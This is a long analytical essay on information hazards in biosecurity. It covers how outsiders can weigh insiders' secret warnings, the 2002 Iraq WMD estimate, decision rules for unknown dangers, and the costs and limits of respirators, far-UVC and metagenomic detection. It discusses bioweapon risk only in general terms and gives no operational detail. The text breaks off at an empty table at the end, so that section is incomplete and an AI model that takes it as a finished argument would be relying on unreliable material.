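Bakerlee and Alexanian say they based their priorities mostly on past weapons programmes and published research. They would bet that such decisions rarely depend on the mechanism of a particular speculative threat. A commenter on *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* applies this to advocacy, advising people to defend each policy with the least hazardous reason that supports it. Natural outbreaks justify most plans for responding to a pandemic, and laboratory accidents justify many preventive measures. On this view, very few policies require discussing deliberate attacks with engineered germs.

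Lewis's answer has two weaknesses. He counts the prevailing views of leading people in effective altruism as less hazardous information, but a donor who relies on those views is already trusting the insiders, which is what Thorstad questions. The insiders also choose whom to tell, and may choose people who are likely to agree with them. Thorstad's suggestion of a health agency was a form of targeted disclosure, so anyone who accepts Lewis's argument needs a separate reason to reject that suggestion.

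### Influence and status

One expert told 80,000 Hours that a few people in biosecurity had used concern about information hazards to gain a great deal of power and influence. The expert liked most of them but said that, on subjects where the expert knew enough to judge their work, "their error rate is not low enough" to justify that kind of trust. The expert also described unhealthy status hierarchies and thought that people have psychological reasons to overrate secrecy.

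This is one person's impression, without figures. People who are wrong about policy might still be right about viruses. But outsiders have no other record to judge by, and anyone who wants them to ignore it should explain why the secret work is better than the visible work.

Secrecy can give people influence without anyone planning it. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* reports that one grant-maker, Open Philanthropy, essentially controlled efforts to bring people into the field, and that its staff were unusually cautious about information hazards. They had little time for individual conversations, so newcomers could not learn how they reached their judgements or criticise them. A researcher quoted in the post complained of a "gospel" of approved projects and was tired of being asked whether working in biosecurity meant working on protective equipment or ultraviolet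 light to disinfect air. The post's writer disclosed that Open Philanthropy was funding her research, so she had something to lose by complaining, which makes her complaint somewhat more credible.

The post also quotes a mentor as saying that advocates who could not explain their reasons were causing a backlash. A commenter pointed out that the post gave no examples. Alexanian supplied a few, but called them suspicion or criticism rather than a backlash.

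An expert who favours openness told 80,000 Hours that keeping reasons secret causes resentment and some ridicule. This expert had met many young scientists who worried that someone might misuse their research but didn't know that anyone was working on the problem. Another expert argued that fixing vulnerabilities usually requires political action, and that governments can't fix vulnerabilities they haven't been told about.

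### The case for tight restriction

Other experts in the same interviews would share very little. One recalled that in the early 1940s even the possibility of an atomic bomb was among the most closely guarded secrets. This expert limits who hears about threat models, examples and even some broad categories of threat, and would go public only when there is no other way to reach the intended audience. Another was tired of colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write another explaining exactly how to misuse it. A third argued that wider access to DNA synthesis has changed the balance since the Fink report, and would not publish the genetic sequences of new viruses that could cause a pandemic.

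Secrecy does not always bring status either, because someone who keeps quiet about a terrible possibility may look self-important. Raising the possibility may make them look like a crank. A fourth expert warned that discussing outlandish scenarios without enough skill can damage the speaker's credibility, which is hard to regain.

Bakerlee and Alexanian add that it is hard to tell who can be trusted. They mention Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, and Bruce Ivins, a US Army biodefence scientist who allegedly posted the anthrax letters of 2001, both of whom had passed official vetting. They also list biodefence programmes among the groups that might create a new weapon after hearing of the idea. These are reasonable grounds for not taking a secret to a government agency, but Bakerlee and Alexanian agree that such caution is "awful" for the field's ability to work out what is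 true.

These arguments give insiders good reasons to keep the details secret, but they give outsiders no reason to think the insiders' estimates are right. An outsider can therefore agree that the details should stay secret and still discount the warning.

### How much a warning is worth

How much to discount an insider's warning depends on how often insiders raise false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feared danger has a 10% chance of being real. Suppose also that an insider who has studied the evidence warns 90% of the time if the danger is real and 30% of the time if it is not. Out of 1,000 such cases, the danger is real in 100. The insider warns in 90 of those and in 270 of the other 900, so 90 of the 360 warnings, or 25%, are correct.

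A second insider who assesses the evidence independently, with the same error rates, will also warn in 81 of those 90 real cases and 81 of the 270 others. Two warnings therefore raise the chance to 50%. Five people who are all repeating one briefing count as one insider, however senior they are:

| Where five people got their warning | Chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|
| One briefing | 25% |
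| Two independent assessments | 50% |
| Three independent assessments | 75% |
| Five independent assessments | 96% |

Even partial copying removes much of the second warning's value. If the second insider adopts the first one's view half the time, two warnings give a probability of 33% rather than 50%.

The rate of false alarms matters just as much. If the insider warned in only 5% of the cases where there was no danger, a single warning would put the probability of danger at 67%, but if the insider warned in 60% of them, it would be 14%. False alarms can come from honest mistakes as well as lies. The discoverers of botulinum toxin H, for example, were wrong about its antidotes.

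Outsiders should also ask who has seen the evidence and isn't worried. If two insiders warn of a danger and a third, judging independently, does not, the chance that the danger is real falls from 50% to 12.5%. This assumes the third insider would stay calm in 70% of cases where there was no danger and in 10% of cases where there was. Outsiders may never hear from this person, because people seldom announce that they have seen secret evidence and were not worried by it.

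### Iraq, 2002

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of assessment, on weapons of mass destruction (WMD) in Iraq. They concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had mobile factories for biological weapons, and had stockpiled between 100 and 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. After the United States invaded in March 2003, investigators could search the country. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements. One of the few claims that held up was that some Iraqi missiles could fly further than the 150 kilometres the United Nations allowed.

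The biological claims rested mainly on one informant, code-named Curveball. Doubts about him arose in late 2002, and he later turned out to be a fabricator. Readers of the estimate could not question him or see how much depended on him.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) found that most of the main judgements in the prewar estimate overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. The estimate did include caveats, such as the admission, quoted in The Vindicator's *INTELLIGENCE Report*, that "we lack specific information on many key aspects" of the Iraqi programmes. But the committee found that the agencies had not adequately explained to policymakers how uncertain their conclusions were. The president's daily briefings made the problem worse. The WMD Commission criticised their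 attention-grabbing headlines and repetition of questionable data, which could make one weak report look like several.

People inside the agencies who might have corrected the errors also presumed that Iraq had an active programme. The Senate committee described this as "group think" among analysts and their managers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*, the CIA discarded information that did not fit this view. The committee also found that the CIA had harmed the wider analysis by abusing its control over information. Most of the basic errors predated the estimate, and the agencies did not correct them in the five months before the war.

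The WMD Commission found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence, and concluded that their officers believed what they told the president. It had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) compared the October estimate with earlier assessments and judged that the shift between them suggests undue influence but doesn't prove it. Motive matters for assigning blame, but an outsider who believed the estimate would have been equally wrong whether or not the error was honest.

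Other countries' intelligence services also thought that Iraq had such weapons. Their agreement would have been strong evidence if each had reached its conclusion separately, and much weaker if they had shared sources or started from the same assumption. The Commission credited the U.S. agencies that were wrong about Iraq with exposing A.Q. Khan's network for spreading nuclear technology and helping to persuade Libya to renounce its weapons, so the Iraq case does not show that secret warnings are usually false.

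### Tests an outsider can use

A listener who can't see the evidence can still ask which of the insider's earlier warnings other people later checked, and how many of those were right. A low success rate can be misleading, though. In the calculation above, three warnings in four are false, yet it could be sensible to act on all of them if the precautions are easy to take and the danger is severe. A warning that led people to prevent a disaster can also look like a false alarm afterwards. The worst sign is an insider who was very confident and wrong, and never explained why.

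It also helps to ask each insider whether they examined the evidence themselves or heard about it from a colleague, which they can often say without revealing the finding. Even insiders who examined the evidence themselves may share a way of thinking. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, subject experts put the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 1%. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many of the experts had probably heard the same arguments, though this doesn't show that they copied each other. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed people with decades of laboratory experience and came away more reassured than the headlines had led her to expect. Insiders from different circles can disagree, so a listener should hear from more than one.

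The interests of both sides matter. Someone who warns of a danger may gain grants or influence, while a scientist whose experiments are under suspicion may gain by calling the danger exaggerated. Testimony is more convincing when the speaker gives something up to offer it, as when a researcher forgoes a publication that would have made her name. But a speaker's interest is only a reason to examine the claim more closely, since people who benefit from a claim are sometimes right.

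An insider's willingness to be reviewed is informative, though less than it may seem, because honest insiders also have reasons to refuse. Suppose that insiders agree to a confidential review 60% of the time when the danger is real and 40% of the time when it isn't. A listener who put the chance of danger at 25% would then lower it to 18% after a refusal. The insider could propose a reviewer whom both sides trust. If the insider rejects every possible reviewer, the listener has good reason to give the claim much less weight.

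The most useful test is whether the advice would hold without the secret. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* gives the example of powered respirators, which blow filtered air to the wearer. At $500 each, enough for 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion before storage, and they last about five years. If they prevented $2 trillion of losses in an extreme pandemic, they would be worth buying when the chance of one during those five years was above 2%. If the public evidence supports only 1%, and a warning from the insider in the earlier example raises that to about 3%, the decision to buy depends on the warning. Ordinary masks that cost $2 billion and prevented $400 billion of losses would be worth buying at any chance above 0.5%, so a government could buy them on the public evidence alone and insist on a private review before spending $40 billion on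 respirators.

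## How should one decide when some dangers are unknown?

A government buying masks can name the danger, a pandemic, and argue about how likely it is. An official dividing a whole biosecurity budget also has to consider dangers she hasn't been told about, because other people keep them private or nobody has discovered them. She can't wait for a complete list, since leaving the money unspent is also a decision.

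The standard way to decide is to calculate an expected value. The official lists everything that might happen, multiplies the value of each possibility by its probability, and adds up the results. The probabilities on the list must add up to 100%, so any possibility left off the list in effect gets a probability of zero.

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist who wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it, or go on paying people to dig it up. She considers only whether the moth will eat the cactus, and overlooks the possibility that it will eat native plants and become a pest itself. The example comes from Australia in the 1920s, where the moth did destroy the cactus, but other animals introduced there to control pests caused serious trouble.

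### The residual entry

One remedy is to add a *residual entry* to the list to stand for everything the decision-maker may have left out. The table shows how this changes the conservationist's calculation. The numbers are invented, and digging up the cactus by hand counts as zero.

| | Moth eats the cactus | Moth ignores it | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 100 | −10 | unknown |
| Probability without a residual entry | 90% | 10% | 0% |
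| Probability with one | 85.5% | 9.5% | 5% |

Without the residual entry, "anything else", releasing the moth is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10 = 89. If she gives that entry 5%, the two listed possibilities contribute about 85. Releasing the moth is still worthwhile unless the average harm from "anything else" is at least about 1,700 units, or 17 times the value of destroying the cactus. If she gives the entry only 1%, the average harm would have to be about 88 times that value.

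She therefore doesn't need exact figures for both the probability and the harm. She can ask whether harm on that scale is believable. Steele and Stefánsson reason similarly in the opposite direction. They imagine a policymaker considering whether to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. She thinks the plan would be worthwhile under every possibility she can describe but still rejects it. Her choice implies that she expects the undescribed possibilities to be bad enough to outweigh the rest, and she can check whether she believes that.

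Evidence for either number is hard to find. A track record can help with the probability. If 2 of 20 earlier introductions of foreign animals had gone wrong in ways that nobody foresaw, the conservationist might start from 10%. The Good-Turing method similarly estimates the probability that the next report will describe a new danger. But neither method measures how bad the surprise will be, and if the worst cases are missing from the record, her estimates of both the probability and the harm will be too low.

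The economists Karni and Vierø (2016) showed how a person's choices could reveal the probability they assign to discovering something unknown and the value they place on consequences that nobody can yet imagine and that may not exist. In a later version of this work, Karni and Vierø interpret that value as how much the person likes being surprised in general. Steele and Stefánsson think people can do better than this by using what they know about similar cases. For example, a policymaker may expect the unforeseen effects of a huge new technology to be harmful because earlier technologies disrupted nature and society in ways nobody predicted.

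Philosophers also disagree about whether the residual entry makes sense. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can think about every other way the world might be, so they use a more modest entry for the possibilities a person suspects she has missed. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends such entries within standard probability theory. She describes discovering a new possibility as learning to distinguish cases that one had previously treated as one. Steele and Stefánsson's doubt matters less for withheld findings, because somebody can already describe them, even if the official can't.

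### When a new possibility appears

Sometimes the official learns what belongs in the residual entry, perhaps because an insider briefs her. Bayes' rule tells her how to revise the probability of a possibility that she has already considered, but not what to do about one that is new to her. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the new possibility should leave the relative probabilities of the old ones unchanged. If A and B are two old possibilities that can't both be true, and P⁺ is the probability after the discovery, then:

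P⁺(A) ÷ P⁺(B) = P(A) ÷ P(B)

Suppose an investigator thinks there is an 80% chance that chicken caused an outbreak of food poisoning and a 20% chance that salad did. She then hears that the guests also ate ice cream. If she gives ice cream a 10% chance, chicken falls to 72% and salad to 18%, so chicken is still four times as likely as salad. The rule doesn't tell her what chance to give ice cream. In this theory, Karni and Vierø also keep the person's attitude to risk fixed.

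The rule seems sensible when the new possibility is simply an extra one. But suppose the investigator had thought the salad unlikely because raw vegetables rarely carry this germ, and now realises that the cook may have chopped it on the board used for raw chicken. She might reasonably decide that the salad is as likely as the chicken. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue for this reason that the rule can't hold in general. A new possibility can change how a person understands the old ones, so no clear line separates the beliefs it affects from the rest.

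Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to similar counterexamples by splitting the process into two stages. The investigator first works out how the new possibility relates to the old ones, then decides how probable each is. This is good advice for someone who hears about a withheld finding, because a new technique may add a danger to her list or make one already on it much more likely.

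### What to expect from being surprised

The official can also think ahead to what she would believe if she knew more. Steele and Stefánsson argue that if she expects only to become aware of more possibilities, her current probability for a danger should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely she thinks each of them is:

P(danger) = P(outcome 1) × P₁(danger) + P(outcome 2) × P₂(danger) + …

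Here P₁(danger) is the probability she would give the danger after outcome 1, and so on. Suppose she now puts the chance of a serious attack at 10%. She thinks a full briefing has a one in four chance of raising her estimate to 28% and a three in four chance of lowering it to 4%. The average is 0.25 × 28 + 0.75 × 4 = 10%. She is certain that the briefing would change her estimate, but she doesn't expect it to make her more worried on average.

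If she did expect that, she should already be more worried. After the briefing she will be as rational as she is now and know more, so she has no reason to ignore the opinion she will hold then. A second argument uses bets. Suppose she now puts the danger at 10% but is sure she will soon put it at 15%. She would sell for $10 a ticket that pays $100 if the danger is real, and later buy it back for $15. She loses $5 whether or not the danger is real. Steele and Stefánsson construct a more complicated set of bets that also works when she isn't sure what she will come to believe.

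They apply the same principle to choices. If the official expects that a full briefing would make her prefer stockpiling masks, she should already prefer it. She can do this without the secret information by honestly guessing how it would change her opinion.

The principle has exceptions. A person who expects to be drugged needn't adopt the beliefs she will hold under the drug, and Steele and Stefánsson also make an exception for experiences that completely change someone's outlook. A briefing could create a milder version of the problem. If the official expects the briefer to mention only the frightening findings, and expects to be swayed by them more than she should be, she should not raise her estimate in advance to match.

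### When a reassuring estimate may be wrong

Published risk assessments sometimes give very low probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a number is really the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an assessment puts the risk at one in a million. There is a one in a thousand chance that its reasoning is flawed, and if it is, the risk is one in a hundred. The total is then:

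0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 = about 0.000011, or 11 in a million

Ten of the 11 come from the possibility of a flaw, so the official should care more about how reliable the argument is than about the figure it produced.

A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study of the medical literature which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Retractions catch only some serious errors. Experts also make mistakes when they know the stakes are high. In 1954, American weapons scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

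The hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues considered fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. They supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment and that the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought that showing it was this low required a separate argument.

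Finding a flaw in a safety argument doesn't show that the danger is real. The safety case for an earlier American collider relied partly on the Earth having survived similar natural collisions. In 2005, when the machine had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had not survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion a year. The earlier estimate had been about two in a billion.

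A withheld finding is one reason a published assessment of a biological danger may be wrong. The assessors may have reasoned perfectly from the literature without knowing of an unpublished experiment that contradicts it. Lewis and colleagues, citing Ord and colleagues, advise that uncertainty about a biological hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating the hazard would do more harm than overestimating it. They add that information that settles how large the hazard is would be especially valuable.

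Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for a possible flaw should raise an extremely low estimate, even though the flaw could also mean that the risk is lower, because almost any other value is higher. The same reasoning lowers very high estimates. If an insider puts a risk at 50%, and there is a one in five chance that the insider's reasoning is flawed and the true figure is 2%, the combined estimate is about 40%. The formula is therefore a reason to distrust both extremely low and extremely high estimates.

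A second argument can make a low estimate much more trustworthy. If two independent arguments support a risk estimate of one in a million, and each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The total risk then falls from 11 to about 1.01 in a million. But if a tenth of the flaws in the first argument would also invalidate the second, it falls only to about 2 in a million. Two assessments based on the same published literature could share a flaw, because one withheld finding might undermine both.

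### A choice that needs no secrets

The official may be able to choose well without knowing the size of any particular danger. Suppose two programmes cost the same. The first is targeted, and removes 60% of the expected harm from the dangers on her list but none from the others. The second is a *broad-spectrum defence*, which works against many dangers without anyone needing to know which will occur. It removes 30% of the expected harm from all dangers, listed or not.

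The better choice depends on the visible share, or how much of the total harm her list covers:

| Visible share | Targeted programme removes | Broad programme removes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48% of all harm | 30% of all harm |
| 54% | 32% | 30% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 27% | 16% | 30% |

The broad programme is better whenever the visible share is below one half. If it removed only 10% of all harm, the visible share would have to be below one sixth. In general, if the targeted programme removes a fraction *a* of the listed harm and the broad one removes a fraction *b* of all harm, the broad one is better when the visible share is below *b* ÷ *a*.

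This assumes the broad programme works as well against hidden dangers as against listed ones. It may not, because nobody could test it against dangers they didn't know about. If it removed 30% of the listed harm but only 20% of the hidden harm, it would be the better choice only when the visible share was below 40%.

If the official is unsure of the visible share, she should calculate it from the average hidden harm rather than average the possible shares. Suppose the dangers on her list account for 200 units of harm, and she thinks there is a 70% chance that the hidden dangers add 50 units and a 30% chance that they add 800. The average hidden harm is 275 units, so the visible share is 200 out of 475, or 42%, which correctly favours the broad programme. That programme removes either 75 or 300 units, about 143 on average, while the targeted one removes 120 in either case. Averaging the two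 possible shares, 80% and 20%, gives 62% and wrongly favours the targeted programme, because the share is smallest when the total harm is largest.

### Preparing for the worst plausible case

The official may be unwilling to say that the chance of large hidden harm is exactly 30%, perhaps because experts disagree and she sees no good reason to prefer one of them. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler developed a theory called *maxmin expected utility* for people in this position. The decision-maker keeps a set of probabilities she considers plausible. For each option, she calculates the expected value under each probability and notes the lowest. She then picks the option whose lowest value is highest.

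Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions will choose as if following this rule. The most distinctive condition is aversion to uncertainty, meaning that a person who finds two gambles equally attractive will like a mixture of them at least as much as either one.

Suppose the official now thinks the chance of 800 units of hidden harm could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, and that the hidden harm would otherwise be 50 units. The table shows the average harm each programme would leave.

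| Chance that the hidden harm is 800 | Harm left by the targeted programme | Harm left by the broad programme |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 205 | 227.5 |
| 20% | 280 | 280 |
| 30% | 355 | 332.5 |

The worst plausible result is 355 for the targeted programme and 332.5 for the broad one, so the maxmin rule favours the broad programme. If she had to pick a single probability and chose 15%, ordinary expected value would favour the targeted programme. The maxmin rule is less extreme than preparing for the worst outcome, because it doesn't treat the 800 units as certain.

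The rule's main weakness is that the decision depends only on the ends of the range. If the official thought the chance was at most 15%, the rule would favour the targeted programme. One alarmed expert can therefore change the decision by persuading her to extend the range to 30%, even if all the others think 10% is right.

The same difference appears in the case of the flawed risk assessment. Ord and colleagues' formula needs a single figure for the risk if the argument fails. If the official can say only that it is between zero and 10%, the total risk is between 1 and 101 in a million, and someone following the maxmin rule would act as if it were 101 in a million.

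The maxmin rule also requires a list of possibilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler's decision-maker knows what the possibilities are but is unsure how likely they are. A danger she hasn't thought of affects none of her calculations, so her list still needs a residual entry.

### How far to assume the worst

A general rule that things are always worse than one knows has no natural stopping point. If hidden dangers justify doubling a risk estimate, someone can argue that dangers hidden even from the insiders justify doubling it again. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on the risks of AI, considers a similar objection, which philosophers call *Pascal's mugging*. If even a tiny chance of disaster matters, anyone could get almost any activity banned by claiming that the disaster would be big enough. The paper replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply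 doesn't help with unknown dangers, since nobody has claimed a particular probability for them.

The principle about future beliefs provides a partial answer. Once the official's estimate matches what she expects to believe after learning more, she has no reason to raise it further. But this only makes her beliefs consistent with each other, and consistent beliefs can still be badly wrong. She also needs evidence about how large the hidden risk is, such as how often researchers withhold severe findings. If she can't say what evidence would have led her to make a smaller allowance for that risk, her allowance probably reflects her mood.

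Hidden considerations can also count against acting. Ord and colleagues discuss the worry that their argument would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They answer that holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. The risks of a precaution may not cancel out. The conservationist's moth was a protective measure, and research to defend against a germ can cause an accident or produce a dangerous finding. Suppose a defensive research project would prevent 20 units of harm but has a 1% chance of causing an unforeseen accident that does 3,000 units of harm. On average, it would do 30 units of harm and prevent 20. The official should therefore add a residual entry to every option, including doing nothing, and compare the totals.

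A decision-maker must also avoid making the same allowance twice. Suppose an analyst starts with a published risk of one in a million, adds 10 in a million for a possible flaw in the reasoning, and reports 11 in a million. Her director assumes that this is the published figure and adds the same allowance, which gives 21. The minister's adviser does it again and gets 31. Each of them has reasoned sensibly, but the estimate has nearly tripled since the analyst's report, even though nobody has learned anything new.

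A second allowance can still be justified if it covers something the first did not. Ord and colleagues note that an argument can include an allowance for errors in its parts, but never a full allowance for the chance that the whole argument is wrong. The director might know, for instance, that the analyst's office tends to miss foreign research. To tell whether the number already includes an allowance for this, the director needs to see its parts separately: 1 in a million from the published assessment and 10 in a million for possible flaws.

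## What precautions work against dangers one cannot name?

Clean drinking water is the most familiar example of a broad-spectrum defence that works. Filtering and chlorinating water removes or kills most germs, including any that nobody has identified. *The Four Pillars*, an October 2025 plan for countering biological catastrophes, notes that public health measures have eliminated or drastically reduced the spread of disease by routes such as water, but that respiratory diseases still cause pandemics in wealthy countries. Much recent work therefore tries to reduce the spread of disease through the air.

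The plan comes from Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team, which Andrew Snyder-Beattie runs. In its introduction to an interview with him, 80,000 Hours reported that the team thinks the plan could cut the worst biological risks by at least half. This is a funder's estimate of its own strategy, and outsiders can't easily tell which threats it covers. They can test the equipment, because measuring how well a respirator filters air doesn't require secret information.

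### Respirators

A respirator filters particles from the air, so it works against an unknown virus as well as a known one. Its *protection factor* is the concentration of particles outside it divided by the concentration inside. At a factor of 100, the wearer breathes in one hundredth of the particles. If an infected person's respirator also filters 99% of the particles they breathe out, someone nearby wearing the same model breathes in one ten-thousandth of what they would if neither wore one. Many reusable models don't filter exhaled air because they release it through an unfiltered valve.

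The table uses prices from *The Four Pillars* to work out the cost of equipping 80 million people, or 1% of the world's population.

| | Protection factor | Price each | One each for 80 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable N95 mask | 10–100 | $0.50–$1 | $40–80 million |
| Reusable half-face respirator | 100–1,000 or more | $20–80 | $1.6–6.4 billion |
| Powered respirator | about 10,000 | $600–2,500 | $48–200 billion |

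The cost of disposable masks adds up because people have to keep replacing them. At the plan's estimate of 25 to 50 cents a day, six months of N95 masks for 80 million people would cost $3.6 billion to $7.2 billion. Reusable respirators would cost about the same and protect better. According to the plan, they are the best compromise between protection and cost.

Respirators do nothing against germs that spread through food or insect bites, and they protect only the people wearing them. Bakerlee and Alexanian suggest thinking about such limits safely by imagining a respiratory virus and describing what it does without speculating about its biology. It might kill 99% of the people it infects, spread as easily as measles, resist every current vaccine, or be infectious for six months before causing symptoms. A six-month delay would defeat a stockpile of respirators, since nobody would hand them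 out until the virus had spread widely.

### Cleaner indoor air

Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps can run all the time, so they don't depend on anyone noticing an outbreak. Far-UVC, the newest option, is short-wavelength ultraviolet light that disables viruses and bacteria but barely penetrates skin, so people can probably stay in the room while it is on. Researchers still need to study its effects on the eyes and on particular groups of people.

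*Exploring Far-UVC*, a post from March 2025, cites a study in which far-UVC lamps cleaned the air as effectively as 184 air changes an hour. US guidance recommends at least five air changes an hour, and operating theatres need 20. If the air in a room is well mixed, five changes an hour halve the airborne germs every eight minutes, while 184 halve them every 14 seconds. The post calls this one of the most promising studies and says real-world data on safety and effectiveness are still to come.

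*Are Far-UVC Interventions Overhyped?* estimates more modestly that germicidal ultraviolet light in general can reduce airborne spread by 30% to 75%. The two figures are compatible because people also infect each other at close range, before the light can act, and in homes and vehicles without lamps.

Whether a reduction of that size is enough depends on how contagious the germ is. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. A 75% reduction lowers this to 0.75, so the outbreak shrinks, but a 30% reduction lowers it only to 2.1, so the outbreak keeps growing. If each person would infect 15 others, roughly the figure for measles, even a 75% reduction leaves 3.75. Lamps and respirators that each independently prevented 75% of infections would lower it to 15 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.94, just low enough for the outbreak to shrink. A defence can therefore work against an unknown germ,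 but nobody can promise in advance that it will be enough.

Progress on far-UVC is slow partly because nobody has enough reason to pay for the evidence. In Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (2025), the research organisation Blueprint Biosecurity argues that no company can afford the studies that cautious institutions expect before they recommend a technology. Blueprint wants to coordinate the research itself, so it has an interest in saying this, but a company that paid for safety studies would indeed also help its competitors. Pandora Report's *Lighting The Way* (2025) warns that installation can be difficult too, because older hospitals may need custom engineering and money up front.

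### Detection and vaccines

An ordinary laboratory test checks for one germ, whereas *metagenomic sequencing* reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, such as sewage. Analysts then look for sequences that are unfamiliar or becoming more common, and can notice a new virus before any doctor has described the disease. If infections double every three days, an alarm raised three weeks earlier comes when there are 1/128 as many. But sequencing only gives a warning, and it can miss a germ that is still too rare in the samples or that people don't shed into sewage. It can also miss a purified toxin, which may contain no genetic material.

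Adaptable vaccines require some knowledge of the germ, but not until it appears. Manufacturers can build factories and test a general design in advance, then insert the genetic instructions for part of the new virus. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccines of this type that December. Eleven months was unusually fast for a vaccine, but a deadlier virus could do enormous damage in that time. A germ that evades the immune response would also be a problem, as the altered mousepox virus was for vaccinated mice. Bakerlee and Alexanian add that some vaccine technologies are themselves dual-use, so even a broad-spectrum defence can create new dangers.

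### Paying for protection against an unnamed threat

*How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* estimates that powered respirators would cost $40 billion, or $8 billion a year over their five-year life, assuming a low price of $500 each and excluding storage. The post argues that anyone asking for this much has to show that a pandemic could do irreparable damage and that ordinary equipment would not be good enough. Both arguments require details about new threats that advocates are reluctant to give.

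One commenter argued that natural outbreaks and accidents justify most such measures, and the post's writer asked whether powered respirators were an exception. The commenter thought the risk of laboratory accidents could probably justify developing very good equipment, and natural outbreaks alone could easily justify stockpiling basic equipment. The commenter also thought that officials rarely calculate expected values, so a fairly likely accident may persuade them as much as an unlikely but far more harmful attack. Defence departments might be different, since their job is to defend against deliberate attacks.

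This reply works better for deciding whether to have a stockpile than for deciding what to put in it. An official preparing for a pandemic like COVID-19 will reasonably buy equipment suited to that, and has little reason to pay many times more for a protection factor of 10,000. If advocates want the extra protection because of an engineered virus, they will eventually have to tell someone why. Cheaper equipment reduces this problem. Suppose reusable half-face respirators prevented $1 trillion of losses in an extreme pandemic, half of what the earlier example assumed for powered ones. Even at $6.4 billion, they would be worth buying if the chance of such a pandemic during their useful life were above 0.64%, compared with 2% for the powered respirators.

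### Assuming that the attacker knows

Computer security has a long tradition of defending against unknown attacks. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century linguist, argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key has to be secret, and the users can change it easily. Many network designers now assume that an attacker has already got in. They divide the network so that one stolen password opens only a small part of it, check requests even from inside, and keep backups out of the intruder's reach.

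Respirators and lamps meet Kerckhoffs's standard fairly well. An attacker who has read a respirator's specifications still can't get an airborne germ through its filter. He might choose a germ that spreads another way, but the respirator would still have helped if such germs tend to cause smaller outbreaks. Running lamps every day also resembles the network designers' precautions, because people do it on the assumption that somebody in the room is already infected.

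Recovery is harder in biology than in computer security. A network administrator can replace a stolen key and restore a computer from a backup, but a doctor can't replace the features of human cells that a virus exploits. People who defend against biological threats therefore have more reason than programmers to keep a specific weakness secret, even if they build defences that don't depend on secrecy.

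### Speaking ten years too early

In their guide, Bakerlee and Alexanian advise newcomers to avoid brainstorming new ways to cause harm, to use well-known historical examples, to focus on broad-spectrum defences, and to consult others before doing something like publishing a blog post. If a conversation drifts towards dangerous details, a participant can interrupt, suggest a safer example or change the subject. Changing the subject without saying why avoids drawing attention to the danger.

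They support this advice with their example of a weapon design that accounts for 5% of catastrophic biological risk over 30 years and becomes widely known ten years early. They say this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk of a catastrophe. That would be right if the design itself had a 5% chance of causing one, but they define the 5% as a share of the risk. If the total risk is 10%, the design contributes half a percentage point. Extending the exposure from 20 years to 30 raises this to three-quarters of a point, so early disclosure adds a quarter of a point, which is a tenth of what they say but still a lot for a global catastrophe.

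The result also depends on how soon someone else would have revealed the design. Bakerlee and Alexanian point out that some ideas emerge slowly. For example, Charles Darwin thought of natural selection about 20 years before Alfred Russel Wallace did. But two groups found the Heartbleed software flaw within days of each other. If the design would have become known after two years anyway, publicising it now would lengthen the exposure by only 7%, from 28 years to 30.

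The table accounts for repairs, which the example leaves out. It shows how many of the 30 years people would be exposed if defenders started work as soon as they heard of the design and eventually removed the danger completely. Without early disclosure, everyone hears of the design in year ten.

| Time needed for the repair | Nobody speaks until year 10 | Someone publicises it now | Someone tells only defenders now |
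|---|---|---|---|
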